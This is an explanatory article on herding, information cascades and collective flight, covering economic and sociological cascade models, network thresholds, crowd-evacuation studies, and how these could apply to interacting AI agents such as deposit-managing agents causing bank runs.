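# Herding, cascades and collective flight among interacting AI agents

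## What herding, cascades and collective flight mean

Herding, cascades and collective flight are forms of collective behaviour in which individuals act partly because others have acted. Economists, sociologists and biologists have studied them for decades in investors, crowds and animal groups. Researchers now also study them in AI agents, which are programs that are built on a language model and act on their own.

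Suppose that a thousand such agents manage deposits at one bank, each for a different customer, and each can see that some of the others have withdrawn. A few more withdraw, then many, and within minutes nearly all the money has gone, although no customer wanted a run and no agent had instructions to start one. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar possibility in a speech on 16 November 2026. According to *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), agents that watch interest rates or signs of instability could move deposits so fast that a run develops in minutes. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make this scenario unlikely any time soon.

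### How agents come to see each other's acts

The language model inside an agent is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. On its own it only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that turns it into an agent. One component feeds observations into the model, another translates the model's output into actions such as running a program, and a memory carries context from step to step. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Another agent's action can influence it only after some trace of that action appears in its observations, which is all we mean by saying that one agent "sees" what another did.

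A count is the simplest trace of other agents' choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents picked and recommended songs from a list of 48. In some runs each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, and in others the list was also sorted by popularity. The agents exchanged no messages and knew nothing about one another beyond these totals. Besides showing popularity, a ranking affects which options an agent sees first.

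Prices carry even less detail. When an agent sells, the price may fall slightly, which gives every trading agent that reads it a weak signal of the sale but doesn't show who sold or why. Human investors may see little more than this. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) think it unlikely that investors learn of each other's holdings of a single stock soon enough to copy them.

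Shared feeds and message boards preserve both what an agent did and what it wrote about it, and one post can reach every reader. A direct message reaches only the recipients the sender picks, but it can contain an argument or a request as well as a report. Shared files are easier to overlook as a source of this information. An agent may open a common folder, find another agent's task half done with a note calling it hopeless, and learn that the other agent has withdrawn without announcing it.

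Who can see whom also matters. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the network determines what information reaches each agent. If ten agents out of a thousand withdraw, the withdrawals look negligible on a public tally. But to an agent that can see only five others, two of them among the ten, they look like a mass withdrawal.

### The four terms

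An agent herds when it makes the same choice as others even though its own information alone would have led it to choose differently. Under Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others decided but doesn't once she learns that they declined, or if she would not have invested but does once she learns that they did. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which the experimenter's helpers stood in the street staring up at nothing, and crowds gathered and stared too. Most of those people would presumably have walked on if no one else had been staring.

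A cascade is a chain of adoptions in which each makes the next more likely, where "adoption" means taking up an action such as buying, joining or leaving. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) gives the example of booing, which builds gradually as each audience member waits to see how many others have already booed. Nobody has to overrule their own judgement, since they may all have disliked the speech from the start. A cascade can therefore happen without herding. The reverse is also possible, if nobody observes the one who followed.

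In an information cascade, it is rational for individuals to ignore their own signal, a private piece of evidence that may be wrong, and follow earlier choices. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with 100 diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner has a tip for B, but she infers from the first diner's choice that his tip favoured A. The two tips cancel out, which leaves only the 51 percent, so she goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing new from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in A without any of them reasoning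 badly, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Researchers use these words inconsistently. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that "herding" has several meanings in economics and that Banerjee's "herd behavior" is essentially what they call an information cascade. They use "herd" for any case where everyone behaves alike from some point on, including when people pool all their evidence and settle on the right answer.

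Collective flight is a cascade in which agents leave, whether by running, selling, withdrawing, or abandoning a place, an asset or a task. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives the mild example of a boring lecture that people sit through impatiently because not enough others have left yet. A flight with no real cause is a false alarm. Leaving can also make things worse for those who stay. In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less money for the rest, so an agent may have good reason to follow even if it has concluded that the first withdrawals were a mistake. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish bank runs from other financial herding because of such direct effects on payoffs.

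### Positive feedback

Positive feedback keeps a cascade going because each act raises the chance of further acts of the same kind. The strength of the feedback depends on the imitation rule, which relates an agent's chance of doing something to how many of the others it can see have done it. If ten withdrawals cause five more on average, and those five cause two or three, the movement dies out. If ten cause fifteen, it tends to grow until few agents are left to withdraw. The reproduction number is the average number of further acts that one act causes, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Some populations also have a tipping point, such as a share of first movers beyond which the cascade takes in most of the population. Formal models show where it lies for a given imitation rule.

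Hashemi and colleagues use the word "stampede" for herding in which each agent's choice changes what later agents see. In their song experiment, every recommendation raised the count shown to the next agent, so small early differences could grow. They stress that influence alone is not enough, since an agent can give in to a majority invented by an experimenter without its answer affecting any other agent.

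Feedback of this kind can lead a population of agents to do something that none of them was instructed to do. As Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, if every deposit agent follows a reasonable instruction to protect its customer's money and treat heavy withdrawals as a warning sign, together they may empty a sound bank.

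*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), whose scenarios include herding by trading agents, calls such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises through the interaction of a system's components and cannot be deduced from the individual components. This is fair as a warning about testing agents in isolation, but too pessimistic if it means that nobody could work out the result beforehand. Granovetter argued that one needs both the individuals' dispositions and a model of how they combine, because replacing one member of a crowd of 100 can turn a full riot into one broken window. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* describes recent work that has predicted the behaviour of whole populations of language models from that of the individual agent.

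### Copying, common cause and organisation

If a thousand agents withdraw their money from a bank within ten minutes, they may have copied each other, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Copying means that agents acted because they saw others act. An agent may do this because it takes the withdrawals as news about the bank, because it calculates that latecomers will get nothing, or because it merely continues a pattern in its input.

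Agents may also act alike because they have the same model, instructions or information, in which case each would have done the same thing alone. Rossman quotes the sociologist Max Weber on people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are reacting to the rain, not to one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma give a financial example, in which interest rates rise suddenly and many investors sell shares at once, each for the same good reason. They call this "spurious herding".

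We should suspect a common cause more readily among AI agents than among pedestrians, because a thousand agents can all be copies of one program. Reid and colleagues separate "monoculture", in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity", in which agents influence each other while they interact. Barr's speech also touched on monoculture, warning about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Monoculture of this kind can cause a run even if no agent sees what the others are doing.

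The remaining possibility is organisation, in which someone recruits the participants or assigns them their parts. Many systems of AI agents are designed this way, with an orchestrator agent that divides up a job and hands out the pieces. Rossman describes how organisation and copying each led American cities to adopt civil service reform. Some cities adopted it because their state government mandated it, while in states that took no action it spread from city to city.

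Real episodes can mix these causes. Bad news might prompt the first fifty withdrawals and copying the other 950, or an organiser might recruit a few agents whom the others then copy. How much each cause contributes affects which remedies will work. Hiding the withdrawal counts would stop a run that spreads because agents see those counts, but not one that happens because the agents share a model.

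### Why the curve alone cannot settle it

Take the thousand deposit agents again, ten of which have already withdrawn at minute 0. Suppose first that they copy. Every minute, each remaining agent looks up one other account at random and withdraws if it finds that account empty. Its chance of withdrawing in that minute therefore equals the share that has already gone. The total then runs roughly like this:

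| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that have withdrawn | 10 | 20 | 39 | 77 | 149 | 275 | 474 | 724 | 924 | 994 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that no agent can see any account but its own. At minute 0 a regulator publishes a damning report on the bank, and every agent runs the same check on it. The check takes most of them between four and eight minutes. If ten agents finish immediately, ten more during the first minute, 19 during the second, 38 during the third and so on, the totals match those in the table.

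Or suppose that one coordinating agent has a list of all thousand accounts and sends out withdrawal orders. It begins with small batches to test whether the transfers go through, moves on to large ones, and finishes with the few accounts that remain. Batches of 10, 10, 19 and 38, continued in the same way, give the same totals as before.

The common-cause version produces an S-curve only if the delays bunch around a middle value. *Heterogenity and the S-Shaped Diffusion Curve* proves that if each individual has a constant chance of adopting per unit of time, the total climbs fastest at the start and then flattens, without the slow beginning of an S, however much that chance varies between individuals. Software that needs several minutes for the same check does not have a constant chance of reacting, so it can produce the S without copying.

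The shape of a curve is therefore some evidence of what drove adoption, if one knows something about the delays. Rossman treats a steep start as a sign of outside forces and an S-shape as a sign of peer influence. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2007) derives the characteristic "footprint" that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave on the curve. But even well-studied data can remain in dispute. The first analysts to study how doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline saw contagion through professional networks, and people still cite the case as an example of it. Rossman reports that later analyses found the doctors had adopted the drug too quickly for colleagues to have mattered much, although some still detect a peer effect, depending on the statistical setup.

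### What each kind of evidence can show

Market records have the same weakness, since they show that many traders moved together but not why. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) objected that earlier empirical work had treated such clustering as herding, when a common reaction to public announcements could also explain it. Bikhchandani and Sharma recommend allowing for public information first and then checking what correlation remains, but they concede that cleanly separating herding from common reactions "may even be impossible". The difficulty with human traders is that nobody can observe what the same investor would have done had she not seen the others.

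An experimenter can give the same AI model the same task repeatedly, changing only the number of peers that have supposedly acted. The results give a response curve, which plots the agent's probability of acting against the number or share of peers that acted. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* points out that older theories of contagion had to assume this relation, whereas researchers can measure it for language models. Hashemi and colleagues compared whole populations, running one "independent world" without peer counts and sixteen worlds with them for each model. A difference between worlds with and without counts is strong evidence of copying, at least for that task and that way of presenting the counts. It does not show whether an agent that copies its peers' choice of songs would also join a bank run.

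Theory and simulation can show what a given imitation rule would lead to, but not whether any real agent follows it. Studies of evacuating crowds and startled animals cover flight from real danger, which the song experiment does not, but their subjects are not language models. Logs of actual incidents, such as the agent swarm of July 2026, are the best place to look for organisation because they can contain the messages and orders themselves. However, investigators cannot rerun an incident with the agents hidden from each other.

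## How local imitation turns into a cascade

In economists' models of cascades, individuals treat other people's choices as evidence about which option is better. Sociologists' models don't specify why individuals follow others, only that each one acts once enough others have acted. The outcome in these models depends on how many others must act before each individual does, and on who can see whom.

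### Ignoring one's own signal

In Banerjee's restaurant example, everyone knew from the start that restaurant A was slightly more likely to be the better one. A wrong cascade can also form when neither option is favored beforehand. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of individuals who each decide whether to adopt something, such as a new tool, that is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each sees the choices of everyone ahead and has an equally reliable private signal, good or bad. Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time, and that anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced flips a coin.

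Ann is first in line and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she adopts. Everyone behind her can then infer that her signal was good. Ben, who is next, adopts if his signal is also good. If it is bad, it cancels out Ann's, and he flips a coin to decide.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have both adopted, and that Cara, third in line, has a bad signal. Her signal cancels out Ann's good one, which leaves only Ben's choice. He may have had a good signal, or had a bad one and adopted on a coin toss. The chance that he would adopt after Ann was 85 percent if the tool is useful (70 percent for a good signal, plus half of the other 30) and 65 percent if it is useless (30 plus half of 70). His adoption is weak evidence for the tool, but it raises Cara's estimate that the tool is useful from 50 percent to 85/(85 + 65), or about 57 percent, so she adopts despite her own signal.

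Cara would also have adopted with a good signal, so Dan, who is fourth, can't infer her signal from her choice. He has the same evidence from Ann and Ben as she had, so he adopts regardless of his own signal, as does everyone after him. If one of Ann and Ben had adopted and the other had not, their signals would have cancelled out and Cara would have been in Ann's position, with the process starting again.

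How often does everyone end up making the wrong choice? Suppose that the tool is in fact useful. Ann and Ben both reject it if Ann's signal is bad (30 percent) and Ben then rejects as well (65 percent), which has a probability of 19.5 percent. They both adopt with a probability of 70 percent times 85 percent, or 59.5 percent. In the remaining 21 percent of cases they disagree and the next pair faces the same odds. In the long run the wrong cascade therefore forms with a probability of 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 percent. The long run arrives quickly, because the chance that five pairs in a row disagree is 0.21 to the fifth power, about 0.04 percent. The same formula gives the results for other signals:

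| Signals are right | One individual alone is wrong | The wrong cascade forms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Even the millionth individual, who sees everyone else's choices, is only slightly more accurate than she would be alone. If eleven individuals instead pooled their signals, each correct 70 percent of the time, and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 percent of the time.

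Banerjee calls the cause of this waste a "herd externality". By following the others, each person withholds her own information from everyone behind her in the queue. He concludes that people who did not yet know their places might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections is as useful to individuals as the full history of who chose what. A public tally of adoptions and rejections is therefore enough to start this kind of cascade.

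### How one new fact can stop it

Once Ann and Ben have both adopted the tool, later adoptions add no evidence about whether it is useful. The probability that it is stays at 59.5/79, about 75 percent, even if a million others follow.

Suppose that a public source that is right only 60 percent of the time now reports that the tool is useless. For the next individual with a bad signal, the probability that the tool is useful drops from 57 percent to 47 percent, so she rejects it. Someone with a good signal would still adopt it. Choices depend on private signals again, so later individuals can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can break a long-lasting cascade. A well-informed latecomer can also break one. In this example, anyone whose private signal is right more than about 75 percent of the time should trust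 that signal over the crowd.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from penalties for deviating, a taste for fitting in, or direct effects on payoffs. Those forces strengthen as more people join. The distinction matters for collective flight because a reassuring fact might stop a bank run that spreads only because people treat withdrawals as news about the bank, but not one in which latecomers lose their money.

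A noisy public announcement before the first choice can leave some individuals worse off, because it can make the early choices reveal less. But repeated announcements help in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth individual has an 81 percent chance of being in the correct cascade if there are no announcements. The chance is 86 percent with an average of one announcement per thousand individuals, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

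Bikhchandani and colleagues' real examples are less convincing than their mathematics. Among 84 growers in one New Mexico village, the share planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 after villagers decided it tasted worse. The researchers suggest that this may have been a wrong cascade that reversed. But the growers could all taste the corn themselves, so a common cause, the taste, explains the collapse at least as well.

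Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that a population can settle permanently on the wrong choice if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is no limit, someone will eventually arrive with evidence strong enough to go against the crowd. Others will infer that she had strong evidence, and the population ends up making the right choice. This may take a very long time, because when earlier choices make the tool 99 percent likely to be useful, only a signal that favours "useless" by more than 99 to 1 will change anyone's mind.

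A wider range of possible actions also helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee (1991) that behaviour generally converges on the right choice if individuals can choose from a continuous range of actions. An agent that moves 30 percent of a deposit reveals more about its evidence than one that can only stay or leave.

### Laboratory tests with people

Anderson and Holt turned this model into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They picked one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b", so a draw pointed to the right urn two times out of three. Six participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and publicly guess which urn had been picked. A correct guess paid $2. In 56 rounds of the main design, the earlier draws were lopsided enough for a cascade to be possible, and one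 formed in 41 of them.

People are more reluctant to follow others than the model assumes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments of this type and found that when following others would have paid better, participants usually did not. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, while someone trying to win as often as possible would do so at any odds above 1 to 1.

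In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the data, although the participants knew the true figure. They redid the analysis with the true values and a largely overlapping dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 percent of the time. In the cases where they should have followed others, participants still earned 87 percent of what they could have, so their mistakes cost them fairly little.

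The correction makes people look better at learning from others, but they are still biased towards their own signals. This bias costs the individual some money but helps everyone who chooses later, because a choice based on a private signal reveals that signal.

### How much company each individual needs

Granovetter starts from the fact that joining a riot is safer when many others have joined, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. Each individual has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that individual does. Researchers who study animal groups call this threshold a quorum.

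Suppose 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. There is now one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

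The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone with a threshold of r(t) or less will have joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a size at which F(r) = r.

Granovetter applies this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops growing at about four people. If it is 13, the total rises slowly through roughly 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 23, then jumps to 45, 94 and 100. The final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly everyone at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and at that point just enough of them riot to trigger the people with thresholds near the average.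 An observer who saw only the first six or seven steps would have little reason to expect the whole crowd to join.

Chance can matter as much as the mix of thresholds. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random from a large city where thresholds from 0 to 99 percent are equally common. Granovetter calculates that 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. Another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent, so that person riots alone. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, even though the city has the mix of thresholds that leads to a full riot.

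Whom people pay attention to also affects whether they join. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out of a riot that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated friendships in a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result for most of the settings they tried was a single rioter, because friendships disrupted the order in which each person had set off the next.

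### The reproduction number

In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, each person who joins brings in exactly one more, so the reproduction number, R, is 1. The riot therefore stops spreading if any one person fails to join.

If R stays below 1, a single adoption leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) adoptions, counting the first. That is 2 adoptions when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A population with R slightly below 1 can therefore produce sizeable cascades, though they eventually die out.

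Even when R is above 1, a movement with few first adopters may die out. If R is 1.5 and the number of followers each adopter attracts follows a Poisson distribution, a movement that begins with one adopter has a 42 percent chance of dying out. With ten independent first adopters, that chance is below 0.02 percent.

R can also change as the movement spreads. It falls when few individuals remain to join, and it can rise when those who ignored one adopter see several.

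### Why more links first help and then hinder

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies thresholds to a random network, where each individual sees only its neighbours. One individual adopts at the start, and each of the others adopts once a given share of its neighbours, say 18 percent, have adopted.

With an 18 percent threshold, a single adopter can move anyone with five or fewer neighbours, because one in five is 20 percent, but not someone with six, because one in six is about 17 percent. Watts calls individuals whom one adopter can move "vulnerable". Early on, adopters are thinly scattered and hardly anyone has two of them as neighbours, so the cascade can grow only through vulnerable individuals.

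To work out R, follow a link from a new adopter to one of its neighbours. Individuals with many links are more likely to be at the other end. If pₖ is the share of individuals with k links and z is the average number of links, the chance that this neighbour has k links is kpₖ/z. Let vₖ be the chance that an individual with k links is vulnerable. If the neighbour adopts, it has k − 1 other links through which to influence others. Multiplying these together and adding up over every possible k gives

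R = Σ k(k − 1)vₖpₖ / z

A small seed can set off a very large cascade if this is greater than 1, which is the condition that Watts derives. For random links and an 18 percent threshold, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Adding links at first gives each adopter more neighbours to influence. Beyond about three neighbours, it matters more that each individual also sees more people who have not adopted, so one adopter has less influence. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* similarly explains that the network falls into disconnected pieces at the lower limit of connectivity, while individuals at the upper limit have too many links to others who aren't adopting.

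This result depends on individuals responding to the share of their neighbours that have adopted. If they responded to the number instead, one adopter would have the same effect on an individual with fifty neighbours as on one with five, and extra links would only help the cascade. We therefore need to know whether agents respond to the share or the number before we can predict whether showing them more of their peers makes a cascade more likely.

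The condition concerns whether a cascade starts and is a poor guide to how far it spreads. Near the upper limit, vulnerable individuals are rare, so nearly every seed dies out. But if one reaches a large connected group of them, the whole group adopts. Individuals who could ignore one adopting neighbour then have two or three, so they adopt too, and the cascade can spread to almost the whole network. Watts offers this only as a plausible explanation for a result that surprised him, that the final size depended on how well connected the whole network was rather than on the number of vulnerable individuals.

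In one set of simulations, Watts gave 1,000 individuals an average of 6.14 neighbours each. In 999 of 1,000 trials the cascades were small, and in one the cascade spread through the entire system. The formula puts R slightly below 1 here, but it is exact only for infinitely large networks. When individuals had a few more links each, large cascades disappeared. A population just inside the limit can absorb hundreds of shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different, so a long record of stability is poor evidence that a population is safe.

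Near the lower limit, about one link per individual, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected individuals are much more likely than others to trigger a large one. Watts also found that large cascades were possible in more networks when individuals' thresholds varied, and in fewer when some individuals had far more links than others.

An R below 1 only protects against small seeds. If a tenth of all agents withdraw at once because of a software fault, many of the others will immediately see several withdrawals. The formula also assumes that an adopter's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. Teams of agents that all watch one another violate this assumption, and two or three early adopters may be enough to bring in the rest of the team.

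### Where software agents may differ

Cara allowed for the chance that Ben had flipped a coin, and Dan realised that he could learn nothing from her choice. A language model may not reason this carefully. If it treats every adoption as a separate signal that is right 70 percent of the time, it will read ten adoptions in a row as odds of almost 4,800 to 1 in favour, when the true odds are about 3 to 1. A cascade among such agents would be much harder to stop, because a single new fact could not outweigh the apparent evidence. Agents as stubborn as the human participants would make a cascade easier to stop. Experimenters can measure an agent's response curve to see which of these patterns it is closer to.

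The models also assume that private signals are independent, so pooling them would give the right answer even when the cascade goes wrong. In a monoculture, pooling the signals would not correct a shared mistake, and anyone who assumed the agents were independent would mistake their agreement for strong evidence. The agents may also have similar thresholds. If every agent waits until 25 percent of the others have left, a small group leaving cannot start a cascade, but once 25 percent have left for any reason, all the rest follow at once.

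Individuals in the queue choose once, in a fixed order, and cannot wait. Software agents may check a tally every few seconds, act at the same moment as hundreds of others, and change their minds. Acting simultaneously can help. If a thousand agents decide before they see any of the others' choices, and their signals are independent, about 700 will choose correctly and anyone who looks at the tally afterwards can tell which option is better. If agents can return as well as leave, the total may swing back and forth, which cannot happen in Granovetter's basic model because people who join the riot never leave it.

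Language models' output is also usually somewhat random, so an agent has a probability of acting rather than a fixed threshold. This makes a first mover likely in a large population. If each of a thousand agents independently has a 1 percent chance of leaving spontaneously, the chance that none leaves is about 1 in 23,000.

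## Evacuating crowds: simulations, experiments and false alarms

People fleeing a building may see where others are heading and decide to follow them. The crowd can also physically block their way. Simulations of evacuations include both effects, which are easy to confuse.

### A crowd as a system of forces

Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek (2000), in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, treat each person as a disc 50 to 70 centimetres wide that obeys Newton's second law, under which mass times acceleration equals the sum of the forces:

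m · dv/dt = m · (v⁰e⁰ − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls)

On the left, m is the person's mass (80 kilograms for everyone) and dv/dt is the rate at which her velocity v changes. The first term on the right is the force she exerts to reach the velocity she wants, which has speed v⁰ and direction e⁰. It depends on the gap between that velocity and her present one, and on τ, the time she needs to adjust, which is about half a second. A person standing still pushes forward with a force of 160 newtons if she wants to walk at 1 metre per second, and 800 newtons if she wants to run at 5 metres per second.

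The two sums add up the forces that other people and walls exert on her. For each other person, the force is

f = [A · exp((r − d)/B) + k(r − d)] · n + κ(r − d)Δv · t

where d is the distance between the two people's centres and r is the sum of their radii. The arrow n points away from the other person, and t points sideways, along the line where the two would rub. The exponential part represents the wish to keep one's distance. With the values that Helbing and colleagues chose, it comes to only 4 newtons when half a metre separates two people. At 20 centimetres it comes to 164, which is enough to hold back someone who wants to walk at 1 metre per second. The parts with k and κ apply only when bodies touch. The part with k resists squeezing, and the part with κ is friction, which grows with Δv, the speed at which the two slide past each other. Walls exert forces of the same kind.

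### Following others through smoke

None of these forces involves copying. Copying enters through the direction e⁰, which can depend on a person's neighbours:

e⁰ = Norm[(1 − p) · (own direction) + p · (neighbours' average direction)]

"Norm" keeps the arrow's length at 1, and the herding parameter p is the weight that a person gives to others. If she would go east on her own and all her neighbours are heading north, she turns 14 degrees north of east when p is 0.2, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, and 76 degrees when it is 0.8. This is an imitation rule, but it governs only the direction in which someone flees, not whether she does.

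Helbing and colleagues applied the rule to 90 simulated people in a smoke-filled room 15 metres square, with two doors that nobody can see, each 1.5 metres wide. Everyone sets off in a random direction, tries to run at 5 metres per second, pays attention to neighbours within 5 metres and bounces off the walls. Anyone who comes within 2 metres of a door gets out.

The most people escaped within 30 seconds at an intermediate value of p, when some people search for themselves and others copy those who have found a way out. When people hardly follow one another, each finds a door only by luck, and nobody else benefits from the discovery. When they follow too much, the crowd moves together and jams at one door while the other is underused. Banerjee's diners also followed one another too much, and too few of them acted on what they alone knew.

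Helbing and colleagues could find no data on real escapes to test the model quantitatively, so the optimum rests on their assumptions. One of these is that somebody will find a door soon enough for following them to help. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* adds that herding can guide a crowd well only if someone knows a suitable solution. A few such people may be enough. In one scenario in *Invisible control of self-organizing agents leaving unknown environments* (2015), whatever the size of the crowd, evacuations failed least often with three informed leaders whom the others did not recognise as leaders. *A kinetic theory approach for 2D crowd dynamics with emotional contagion* (2020) reports that some simulation studies found a mixture of following and searching helpful, while others found any amount of following harmful. In the paper's own simulations, the mixture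 worked better.

### Why hurrying can slow a crowd down

In another of Helbing and colleagues' simulations, 200 people leave a room through a single door 1 metre wide, and all of them head for it from the start. Up to a desired speed of about 1.5 metres per second, the room empties sooner if people want to move faster. Above that speed, it empties more slowly the faster they want to move, which is called the "faster-is-slower effect". People in a rush press together until they touch, and friction locks them into an arch across the doorway. When the arch breaks, a group of people spills out and a new arch forms. At desired speeds above about 5 metres per second, the pressure injures some people, who then become obstacles for the rest.

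Everyone in this simulation heads for the same door because it is the only one, so their movement has a common cause and involves no copying. The delay comes from crowding and friction at the door. Helbing and colleagues therefore suggest physical remedies, such as wider exits or a column placed off-centre in front of the door. Real blockages also clear more easily than simulated ones. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) points out that people can often free themselves by turning their shoulders, but turning makes no difference to the simulated people, who are round discs.

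Crowding can still reinforce itself. In the model, people who make slow progress become impatient, and their desired speed rises towards a maximum in proportion to the shortfall. If someone wants to walk at 1 metre per second, could run at 5, and is managing only half the speed she wants, her desired speed rises to 3 metres per second, well into the range where hurrying slows everyone down. The longer wait then makes people push even harder. This positive feedback doesn't require imitation, because each person reacts to her own delay.

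### What people do when they choose an exit

In *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized*, Haghani, Sarvi and colleagues (2016) studied how much real people follow others by staging 20 mock evacuations with up to 150 participants. The artificial building had two to four exits, each 50 or 100 centimetres wide, and a large obstacle hid some of them from view. The experimenters told participants to compete to get out as if they were running from an acute threat. Trained coders extracted 3,015 exit choices from the video. The researchers also interviewed 169 people as they left the real building on which the mock one was based, and asked each which exit they would take in 14 pictured emergencies.

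The effect of seeing others run to an exit depended on whether the chooser could see the exit itself. In the statistical model fitted to the mock evacuations, ten more people running towards a visible exit lowered the odds of choosing it over another by about a fifth, while ten more running towards a hidden exit multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Ten more people already crowding around an exit lowered the odds by about three quarters. Each factor affected the answers to the pictures in the same direction as it affected choices in the mock evacuations. The explanation in *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized* is that people who can see an exit expect others' movement towards it to cause a queue, while people who can't see it treat the same movement as information.

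Haghani and Sarvi (2019), in *‘Herding’ in direction choice-making during collective escape of crowds*, then isolated the crowd's influence by making the possible directions physically symmetric. They ran the experiment with 117 people on a basketball court at the University of Melbourne. In the high-urgency runs, two teams competed for money by trying to get out faster. Participants tended to avoid the direction the majority had taken, and the larger the majority, the less likely they were to follow it. Urgency did not reverse this tendency and in some situations strengthened it. Haghani and Sarvi therefore object to drawing conclusions about people from ants, which in some experiments used two identical exits equally when calm but favoured one when exposed to a repellent. They limit their own conclusion to people who do not face much uncertainty.

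In *Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues (2016) had 36 participants sit at computers and move together through a virtual building with four exits, only one of which worked. Some saw an arrow pointing to the working exit. The others knew that there might be informed people among them, but not who they were. In the low-stress version, there was no time limit and everyone who got out earned 50 points. In the high-stress version, the building had dim light, fires and flashing red lamps, and participants lost 100 points if they failed to escape within 50 seconds.

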